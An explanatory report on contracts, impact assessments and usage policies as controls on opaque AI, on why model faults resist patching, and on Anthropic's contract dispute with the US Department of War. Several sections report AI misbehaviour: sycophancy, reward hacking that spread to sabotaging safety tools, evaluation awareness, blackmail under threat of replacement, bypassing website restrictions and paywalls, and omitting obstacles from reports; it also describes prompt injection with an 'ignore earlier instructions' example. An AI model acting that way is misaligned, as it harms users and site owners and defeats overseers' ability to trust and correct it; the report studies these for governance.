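# Contracts, impact assessments and policy enforcement as controls on opaque AI systems

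## Opaque models and the three organisational controls

An organisational control on artificial intelligence is a duty, process or sanction that applies to the people who build, sell or use an AI system, rather than a change to the system itself. A contract between a seller and a buyer can contain such controls. So can a law that requires a public body to write an impact assessment before using a model, or a company's rules on what customers may do with its model, if someone enforces them. Lawyers, regulators and companies have turned to these controls largely because nobody can fully understand how a modern AI model reaches its outputs.

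Such a model consists mainly of weights, often billions of numbers that are set during training and determine the model's behaviour. No programmer writes the rules by which the finished model answers a question or scores an application form. An engineer who finds a fault in ordinary software can often fix it with a patch that leaves the rest of the code unchanged, but can seldom repair a model's weights so precisely.

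A model is opaque when neither outsiders nor its makers can fully read or explain how it gets from input to output. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes him in support of its claim that nobody can say, line by line, how the company's model Claude wrote a given sentence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international panel of experts, attributes this opacity to training, which spreads what a model has learned across billions or trillions of weights, so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for any one behaviour.

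### Secrecy, expertise and scale

People call systems black boxes for different reasons, and the remedies differ too. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms that classify and rank. The first is secrecy, when a company or state knows how its system works but does not disclose it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot understand code even when they are given it. The third is the scale and complexity of learned models, which can make them too difficult for even an expert with full access to understand.

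Opacity is easiest to fix when secrecy is its only cause. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, builds on Burrell's scheme and gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical model that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Any reviewer with the right training could assess COMPAS if the vendor did not claim it as a trade secret, so a law that forced disclosure would restore oversight. Disclosure achieves much less for a large learned model. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) points out that even someone who has all the weights may be unable to find what caused a particular output.

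Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system, a point that *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws from Burrell's account. A system that is understandable in principle may still be opaque in practice to the person using it. Lack of training is one cause, but even a competent engineer cannot work through every connection in a very large model.

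Developers and deployers differ in how well they can understand a model, which affects who should carry which duty. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, holds the weights, the training data and its own test results, and employs people who can interpret them. The opacity that remains for the developer comes mainly from scale. A deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a product, service or decision, is usually in a worse position to understand it.

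In an invented example, a town council wants to handle housing benefit claims faster, so it buys a screening service from a vendor that has trained its own model. Council staff send each claim to the vendor's servers and get back a score for how likely the claim is to contain an error. Claims with high scores go to a caseworker for checking, and the rest go straight to payment. The vendor keeps the weights and training data secret, and nobody on the council's staff could interpret them. Even with the files and staff who could interpret them, the council could not fully explain why one claimant scored high. This secrecy is typical. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in development and how their models did in internal tests, but they do not disclose much of this information.

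Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models, may reduce the opacity that comes from scale. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the AI startup Goodfire, Cammarata argued that neurons, a network's small computing units, are far easier to understand than the field had believed. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron) have one main job, and that only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the share depends on the thresholds chosen. Other researchers were unconvinced, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated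 that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata's and Hilton's figures probably measure different things, since one can label what a neuron responds to without knowing how large numbers of neurons combine to produce a score.

If Cammarata is right, the first to benefit will be whoever holds the model's weights, which the council does not. The council would depend on the vendor's explanations, and those call for some caution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) discusses findings that several influential explanation methods produce plausible-looking accounts even of randomly initialised networks, which have not yet learned anything. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon showed a statistically significant response to photographs of people. The council could not tell from a list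 of reasons beside each claimant's score alone whether those were the real reasons.

### What each control requires

A contract binds the vendor and the buyer. They agree its terms before the model comes into use, when the buyer has the most bargaining power, and the duties last for the life of the agreement. The council's contract might require the vendor to test the model on a sample of past claims, give notice before it changes the model version, log every score and let the council suspend the service. The council might promise to use the scores only for housing benefit. If the vendor breaches the contract, the council can withhold payment, claim damages or terminate, as far as the contract and the courts allow. A claimant whose rent money arrives late is not a party to the contract and usually cannot sue under it. The contract also does not bind companies further up the supply chain.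 If the vendor had rented its model from another company, it could keep its promises about the weights only as far as its agreement with that company allowed.

An impact assessment is a written review of whom a system may harm and how, which an organisation makes before or during the system's use. A statute, a government directive or the organisation's own policy may require it. Here the council, as deployer, would write it. Its officers would list the groups that the screening might hurt, such as people with several short-term jobs, whose forms look irregular because their income changes from week to week. They would judge how serious a late payment is for such a household, choose a safeguard such as a ten-day limit on checks, and name the official who approves the result. They would revisit the assessment whenever the vendor changed the model. If a statute requires the assessment, a regulator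 or a court may be able to make the council complete it or stop using the system until it has, but skipping one required only by the council's own policy may lead to no more than a question from an auditor.

A usage policy sets out what people may do with a model. Developers write these policies for their customers, and employers write them for their staff. The council's policy might say that caseworkers may use a score to decide which claims to check, but may never give it as a reason for refusing a claim. This control operates day by day while the system is in use, and the council could enforce it only if it could detect violations. Its software would therefore record who saw which score, and a supervisor would read a sample of refusals every month. A caseworker who broke the rule might receive a warning, lose access to the system or be dismissed. The vendor would also have a policy for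 the council, perhaps banning the use of scores as evidence in fraud prosecutions, and could suspend the council's account if it broke the policy.

### The argument for controlling organisations

Suppose that six months later the council finds that claimants with several short-term jobs are sent for checking three times as often as everyone else, though caseworkers find hardly any errors in their claims. Neither the council nor the vendor can say which weights are responsible, but the contract still entitles the council to demand a new test and suspend the service. The impact assessment had already identified this group and limited the delay to ten days. If staff followed the usage policy, no one has lost benefit on the basis of a score. Some people were paid late, a real but limited harm that the council can put right.

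A model's effect on people depends heavily on the purpose someone gives it, who has access to it, which tests it had to pass, whether anyone monitors the results and who is liable when things go wrong. An organisation can settle all of these without inspecting the model's weights. For some of them, seeing inside the model would not help. For example, a fully transparent screening model could still be used in a fraud prosecution, a use its designers never had in mind.

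Courts and regulators already work this way. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the secret method behind COMPAS, so it limited how judges could use the tool. Rost recounts that the court required written warnings about the tool's limitations and barred judges from treating the score as the deciding factor in a sentence. Rost also observes that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its internal architecture. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI and can recall them. Governments have also long required factories and banks to plan for and manage their own risks without prescribing the technical means, an approach scholars call management-based regulation.

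Empirical evidence also supports placing controls where people use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did, so the tests alone would not have revealed the difference.

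Liability is the weakest item on the list, again because the model is opaque. The same report notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. A contract can partly avoid these problems by making the vendor pay for a defined outcome regardless of cause, such as a false alarm rate above an agreed ceiling, though this helps the council more than the claimant.

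The argument also assumes, often without saying so, that someone can observe how the model behaves and has the power to act on what they see. Rost writes that theories of governance presuppose that overseers need to evaluate what they oversee, but rarely spell this out. Rost also borrows a fuller list of what accountability requires from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone must be able to see the conduct, a competent body must be able to demand a justification for it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The council would not see the problem if it kept no records by type of employment, or if the people it paid late gave up without complaining. Even if it saw the problem, it could not act on it if the contract had no suspension clause, or if it had already dismissed the caseworkers who used to screen claims by hand.

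A developer that runs its own model is in a much stronger position. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed during limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks. The company paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and restored access on a limited scale. This is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, but it illustrates both halves of the premise, since the company could watch the model at work and could withdraw it.

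Observation may get harder as models improve. Rost cites evidence that the most capable models can detect a safety evaluation with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their outputs. If so, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour in use. Rost also hypothesises that oversight comes under more strain as systems outgrow their overseers. This rests on one analyst's ratings of six arrangements, and Rost concedes that the weaker institutions in the sample may explain the pattern equally well. For a benefits-screening model, the problem is more likely to be that nobody kept the figures.

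### Four levels of evidence

The evidence people offer that such controls work often shows only something easier to establish, such as that an organisation adopted them. It helps to check separately whether the organisation followed a control after adopting it, whether the control changed a decision or a system, and whether it reduced harm.

Adoption is the easiest thing to show about these controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 AI companies with a frontier safety framework, a document setting out the tests and protective measures a developer intends to apply as its models become more capable. The number had more than doubled within the year.

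There is less evidence that companies follow such commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found compliance with earlier voluntary commitments varied from measure to measure. It also notes that outside assessments of compliance with the newer frameworks remain limited.

The same report has a better example of a changed decision. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a danger threshold, and they applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. Written rules appear to have changed how these companies released their models, though a cautious company might have done the same without them.

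To show that it had reduced harm, the council would need evidence that it wrongly delayed fewer claims after changing its procedure than before, or fewer than a similar council that changed nothing. Such evidence is rare. The 2026 report describes evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management as limited, and cites the lack of incident reporting and monitoring as one reason.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a council can complete every assessment on time and still buy the same system on the same terms. These four levels are the standard for every case that follows, from a military contract to a city's hiring law. Missing evidence at the level of harm does not prove that a control failed, since in many cases nobody has measured the harm.

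## Why faults in an AI model are hard to patch

The council in the invented example could not expect its vendor to fix the screening model the way a software company would fix an ordinary program, by finding and correcting whatever made the model single out people with several short-term jobs.

An online shop sells kitchen knives only to customers aged 18 or over. Its program should check that the customer's age is greater than or equal to 18, but the programmer typed "greater than". A customer who has just turned 18 complains that the shop refused her order.

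An engineer reproduces the fault by entering an age of 18. The program refuses the sale every time, though it handles 17 and 19 correctly. The engineer searches the code for the refusal message, works back to the comparison that triggers it, and fixes the comparison with a one-character change. Testing is quick because the old and new comparisons give different results only at 18. The engineer also runs the shop's other automatic tests, in case some part of the program relied on the mistake. Then the shop releases the new version and keeps the old one in case of trouble.

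Many software faults are hard to fix. Some appear only under heavy load, and some patches break something else. Still, an engineer can read the code and can usually limit a change to a small part of it.

### Where each step fails for a model

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and small differences in wording can change its answer, so a fault may appear in one conversation and not in the next. To reproduce the fault, the developer has to measure how often it happens. If a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the fault about 90% of the time. The developer would need to test about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The council's screening model might give the same form the same score every time, but its fault was also visible only in the statistics.

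The cause is even harder to locate because a single weight may contribute to spelling, arithmetic and tone, and no line in the model corresponds to a rule such as "flag people with several jobs".

Developers change an AI model indirectly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company asks a model for responses and rates them with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely. The engineers choose the signals and how much each one counts, but not which of the model's weights will change or what other behavior will change as a result.

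The shop's engineer could reason about every possible age, but a model's developer can test only a sample of the possible prompts, and the new version may behave differently on any of the others. Releasing the new version is the easiest step for a developer that runs the model on its own servers. But people who have downloaded the model's weights keep the fault until they replace their copy. A customer may also find that a product built around the old version works worse with the new one, which is one reason to want a contract clause on retraining.

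### Retraining and fine-tuning

A developer can retrain a model from an early stage with different data or reward signals. This is expensive for a large model and effectively produces a new one, which needs a full set of tests. Fine-tuning, a shorter period of further training on selected examples, costs much less. The council's vendor could fine-tune the model on claims that people with several jobs had filed and caseworkers had found to be correct. Scores for that group would probably fall, perhaps even for claims that do contain errors.

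Training a model on one subject can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the same code was for a computer security class, so the model had apparently learned something more general from the context than how to write bad code.

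That experiment used deliberately bad examples. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports a case closer to normal development, from Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Researchers trained an experimental model on real coding tasks used in developing Claude. The model learned to cheat on them, and it also began to cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. A developer that tested only the chat behaviour would have concluded that the training had fixed the model. More varied safety training worked better.

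Routine upgrades have milder side effects, but a newer and more capable model can still be worse in particular ways. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's summary of its safety tests. Both models scored about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI also found that they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) less well than before, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. OpenAI found both regressions through testing, which is some evidence that testing works.

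### Editing facts and unlearning

Model editing, which alters a few weights to change a single fact, is the closest thing to a patch. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model recalls a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They scrambled the model's representation of the subject so that the model could no longer give the answer, then restored its internal signals one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The network calculates in successive stages called layers, and the signals that mattered most were in the middle ones.

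In such a layer, a list of numbers, *k*, represents the subject. The model multiplies *k* by a table of weights, *W*, and the result carries information about the subject. The researchers calculated a new table, *W′*, so that *W′k* would carry the new fact, for example that the tower is in Rome, while the results for other subjects changed as little as possible. The edited model gave the new answer even when the question was worded differently.

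Later work suggests that editing a fact in a model is less like finding and changing a line of code than it first appears. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to which layer to edit. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether related answers change too. If an edit changes a model's answer about who someone's father is, its answer about that person's siblings should also change, but in edited models it often did not. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave better results than changing the weights. Most of the faults that worry regulators are not errors of fact. Correcting one entry cannot fix a tendency to flatter or a bias against people with irregular incomes.

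Unlearning aims to remove something a model has learned, such as private data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. The reliable way is to train the model again without the material. Methods that need less computation adjust the finished model until it no longer produces the material, but this may only hide it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The treated models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, so a test at that stage would have shown a mostly successful deletion. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, a common way to make models run on cheaper hardware, raised the figure to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change.

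### Instructions, filters and rollback

Developers can also try to correct a fault without changing the model's weights. The fastest way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A developer can rewrite it in minutes and undo the change just as fast. But the model may not always follow the instructions, and the new text affects only products that include it.

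Filters check a model's inputs and outputs, and can block actions as well as text. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter for the company's own test environments. When a model tries aggressively to probe or leave the environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access, the filter blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action does not remove the model's tendency to attempt it. Filters also make errors, and a stricter setting usually blocks more harmless work along with the harmful work.

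Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is the most dependable remedy for a fault introduced by an update, since the developer already knows how the old version behaves. But it also removes the update's improvements, and it cannot fix a fault that every earlier version shares.

### How far interpretability has come

Developers could repair faults more precisely if they could see which internal processes cause them. Cammarata and Hilton's dispute over how much of a model people understand is unresolved, but researchers can already put some findings to use.

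Researchers can trace parts of a model's calculation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the textbook method of carrying the one, which did not match the calculation they had traced. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only part of what the model was doing. Most of those prompts were short, and a benefits form with several pages of supporting letters would be much harder to trace.

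Researchers can also find internal signals that accompany misconduct and sometimes influence it. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied models damaged in the way Betley and colleagues had described. They found a signal associated with toxic characters that helped predict which models would misbehave. Turning it up made a model behave worse, and turning it down made it behave better. According to Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*, Anthropic's researchers found a comparable signal, which they called "desperation", in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely in controlled tests. In one test, the model played an email assistant facing replacement at a fictional company.

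These findings could give developers early warnings and help them choose what to train against. To patch the fault, however, a developer would have to know that the signal accounts for all of it, including in untested situations, and that suppressing the signal would not impair useful behaviour. A signal that makes misconduct more likely may also help the model write convincingly about a desperate person.

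### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. OpenAI found that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. According to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

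OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. Memory also made it worse in some cases.

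The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and the small share of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style than with sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

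OpenAI's description implies a further weakness in the trial with users, although the company does not put it this way. Such trials use thumbs-up ratings as one of their measures. If those ratings had pushed the model towards flattery in training, a trial that relied on them would tend to reward the same flattery. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but no more likely to expose the fault.

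OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The software developer Simon Willison had found the company's first explanation "relatively thin", but the later, longer one reminded him of a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a system failure (Willison, 2025). It has the timeline and candour of a postmortem, but OpenAI could offer only several changes that "may have played a part", whereas engineers writing one for the knife shop could name the wrong comparison sign as the cause.

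OpenAI could easily withdraw the faulty version because it controlled every copy in use and still had a good earlier one. The lasting remedies it announced were largely organisational. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, and to give more weight to expert testers. On the four levels of evidence, the withdrawal counts as a changed decision, while the promises show only adoption.

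### Prompt injection

A rollback would not fix prompt injection, a weakness common to all current language models. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one applicant adds hidden text instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

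The title refers to an older attack on databases. Websites query databases in a language called SQL, and poorly written programs once pasted whatever a visitor typed straight into the query. A visitor could type a command instead of a name, and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Better habits and safer defaults spread only after a decade of break-ins, but the attack is now rare on websites.

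David C argues that language models have nowhere to put such a barrier. A model receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens, or small pieces of text, and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give priority to real instructions, or try to detect attacks. Each lowers the risk, but none separates instructions from data as a database does. A filter that blocks known phrases is particularly weak, since an attacker can keep rewording the attack.

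David C writes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, but he does not claim that this has been proved. A different kind of model might allow a firmer barrier. His argument is persuasive for the models now in use because it rests on how they process text rather than on a list of successful attacks.

Partial defences help less against an attacker than against an accident. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is one reason to log failed attempts, as David C recommends. Attackers usually have to refine their methods, and their early failures may reveal them.

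The article's main advice is to assume that an attacker can fool the model, and to limit what the model can do. A model that reads emails from strangers should have no more power than those strangers have. By that rule, the council's screening model could read a claimant's letters and produce a score, but could not approve a payment. A hidden instruction might still do harm by producing a wrong score, but it could not send anyone money. David C suggests that a language model may not suit the task if the remaining risk is too great.

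### Claude's actions on real websites

Models can also overstep limits when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases the company found in its own tests and daily work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

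Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal, and considered them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to rely on the company's own judgement of the harm.

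An agent's tendency to work around restrictions is hard to train away because it closely resembles behaviour that users want. A person who asks an agent to collect figures from the web will be pleased if it finds a second source when the first link is broken. The same persistence is a fault when the obstacle is a payment page. The model has to distinguish the two cases by what the obstacle is for, and a developer who trains it to give up more readily may get a model that abandons legitimate work.

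*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company could do this without finding the cause of the fault in the model's weights. As long as the block holds, a model in such an evaluation cannot submit a form on a real website, even if it would otherwise try to. But the suspension did not cover internal use outside evaluations, where some of the cases occurred, and customers who want an agent to book travel or order supplies need it to have web access. Tests on imitation websites may also be less realistic, so the company may learn less about how its models behave on real ones.

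Rare faults matter more when a model produces many outputs. Anthropic's monitoring found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the company's safety report for that model. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 100 cases per million outputs.

### How far "cannot be patched" is true

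Technical changes often make a fault much rarer. The same notes, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, report a total failure rate of 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview in one set of tests, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Under harder conditions, where testers had already written the opening of the model's output, Mythos Preview still took destructive actions in 18 to 25% of cases, compared with 40 to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. How complete the improvement looks therefore depends heavily on the test. The improvement also came with a new model, so it is weak evidence of how well anyone could have repaired the old ones.

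Anthropic has also made progress on blackmail, which earlier Claude models had attempted in staged tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and that it considers newer models entirely free of the problem. A later, more cautious post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but presents new cases of related misconduct in other settings, such as altering records and mislabelling a transcript.

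According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, plain instructions added to Codex, the company's coding agent, made the two models much less likely to leave obstacles, such as a missing file, out of their reports. This took little time or effort, and for a Codex user it may be nearly as good as a patch. But a business that uses the same models in its own software has to add similar instructions itself and check that they work there.

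Developers can rarely patch a fault in an AI model in the strict sense, which would mean finding the unwanted behaviour in the weights, changing only that behaviour and verifying that everything else has stayed the same. Editing a single fact comes closest, but even that often leaves related answers inconsistent. Developers can still often make a known fault rare, withdraw the version that introduced it, or remove the access that makes it dangerous.

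Vendors usually cannot guarantee that a fault is gone, so someone has to decide how much of it is acceptable for a given use. If claimants with several jobs were sent for checking three times as often as others, and the vendor's fine-tuning reduced that to 1.2 times, the council would have to judge whether that was good enough. It would also have to measure the figure again after every new version.

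## Anthropic's contract dispute with the US Department of War

Anyone who buys a model that nobody can reliably patch has to decide which uses it is good enough for. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, disagreed about who should make that decision. Anthropic wanted to keep two bans on what the military could do with Claude, while the department wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. One federal court has since ruled against the department and another for it.

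The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. Judge Rita Lin issued it on 27 August 2026 and decided the case without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered.

### Claude in defence agencies

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the department started using Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic makes for national security customers and supplies through partner companies' platforms. That July the department's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department.

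Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for this customer. The version in force in January 2026 allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It kept two bans that had been there from the start, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling of 25 September, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), said lethal autonomous warfare might involve Claude identifying a military target by itself, deciding that the conditions for an attack had been met, and launching the weapon.

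The department was not concerned about the bans at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified computing work.

### What the contract could and could not control

Lin found that the usage policy, as it applied to the department, was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically. After the company hands a model over to the department or a main contractor, it has no further part in the deployment. It cannot read the department's prompts or directly observe how the department uses the model, and it cannot alter the model or shut it down.

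Anthropic has more control over the commercial version of Claude than over Claude Gov. In the commercial version, its safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

Suppose an analyst gave Claude Gov the phone records of a million Americans and asked it to identify everyone who had attended a protest. The monitor might record a high score, but the score would stay within the department. Anthropic would learn of the request only if an official, a partner company or a journalist revealed it. It could then complain, claim a breach of contract or refuse to supply the next model, but the model already in place would keep working.

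The ban could still have had some effect inside the department, because a lawyer or commander who doubted a proposed use could point to a written term that forbade it. It is not known whether anyone did. In terms of the four levels of evidence, the department's suppliers had adopted the bans, but there is no public evidence on whether the department followed them.

A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product can learn about it only by asking, and the department held such a question against Anthropic. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive raised a question about Claude's use with a company that supplied the department with operational software. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic took no further action, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department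 that the company had no objection to the use. The department nevertheless gave the questioning as one of its reasons for considering Anthropic a threat.

### The "any lawful use" clause

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing whether to put Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services.

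Such a clause keeps the law as a limit but removes the supplier's say over uses that the law permits or has never addressed. Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written for. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people. Its staff would never have time to piece them together, but a model could do so for every person in the records.

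Anthropic agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions but not the two bans. From early December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract terms. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, or the department would designate it a supply chain risk. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

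Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

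### Anthropic's case

Amodei based his case largely on how the models behave. He told the department that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how the department conducts operations. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also thought that Claude, if used for mass surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered more than once to help it move to another supplier.

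The argument from reliability is strongest for weapons. Claude's unintended actions on real websites show that a model can overstep its limits, and mistakes with weapons are harder to undo than mistakes on a website. But the argument holds only while models are unreliable. If later models did better in realistic tests, Anthropic would have to drop the ban or find another reason for it.

Concerns about reliability explain the surveillance ban less well. A model that never made mistakes would make mass surveillance more effective, which is what its opponents fear. Anthropic gave a second reason, that removing these limits would "contradict our deeply held values". That position is political as well as technical, and the department had grounds for treating it as political.

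### The department's case

The department objected first to what it called a veto. In its view, the president, Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a company should not be able to forbid something they allow. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. A commander with minutes to act could not sensibly wait for a supplier's permission.

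The wording of the bans made this worse, because someone has to decide whether a particular operation involves mass surveillance or autonomous warfare. The appeal court's majority thought the episode with the software company had left the department unsure whether the bans covered an operation already under way.

Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the department in court. Thayer wrote that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. On this view, even an honest supplier is a problem for planners if it might withhold a capability.

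"Veto" overstates Anthropic's power, because the company could not stop the department from doing anything with a model already deployed. The bans depended on the department keeping its word. If the department intended to obey its contracts, it cared about the bans because they would limit what it did.

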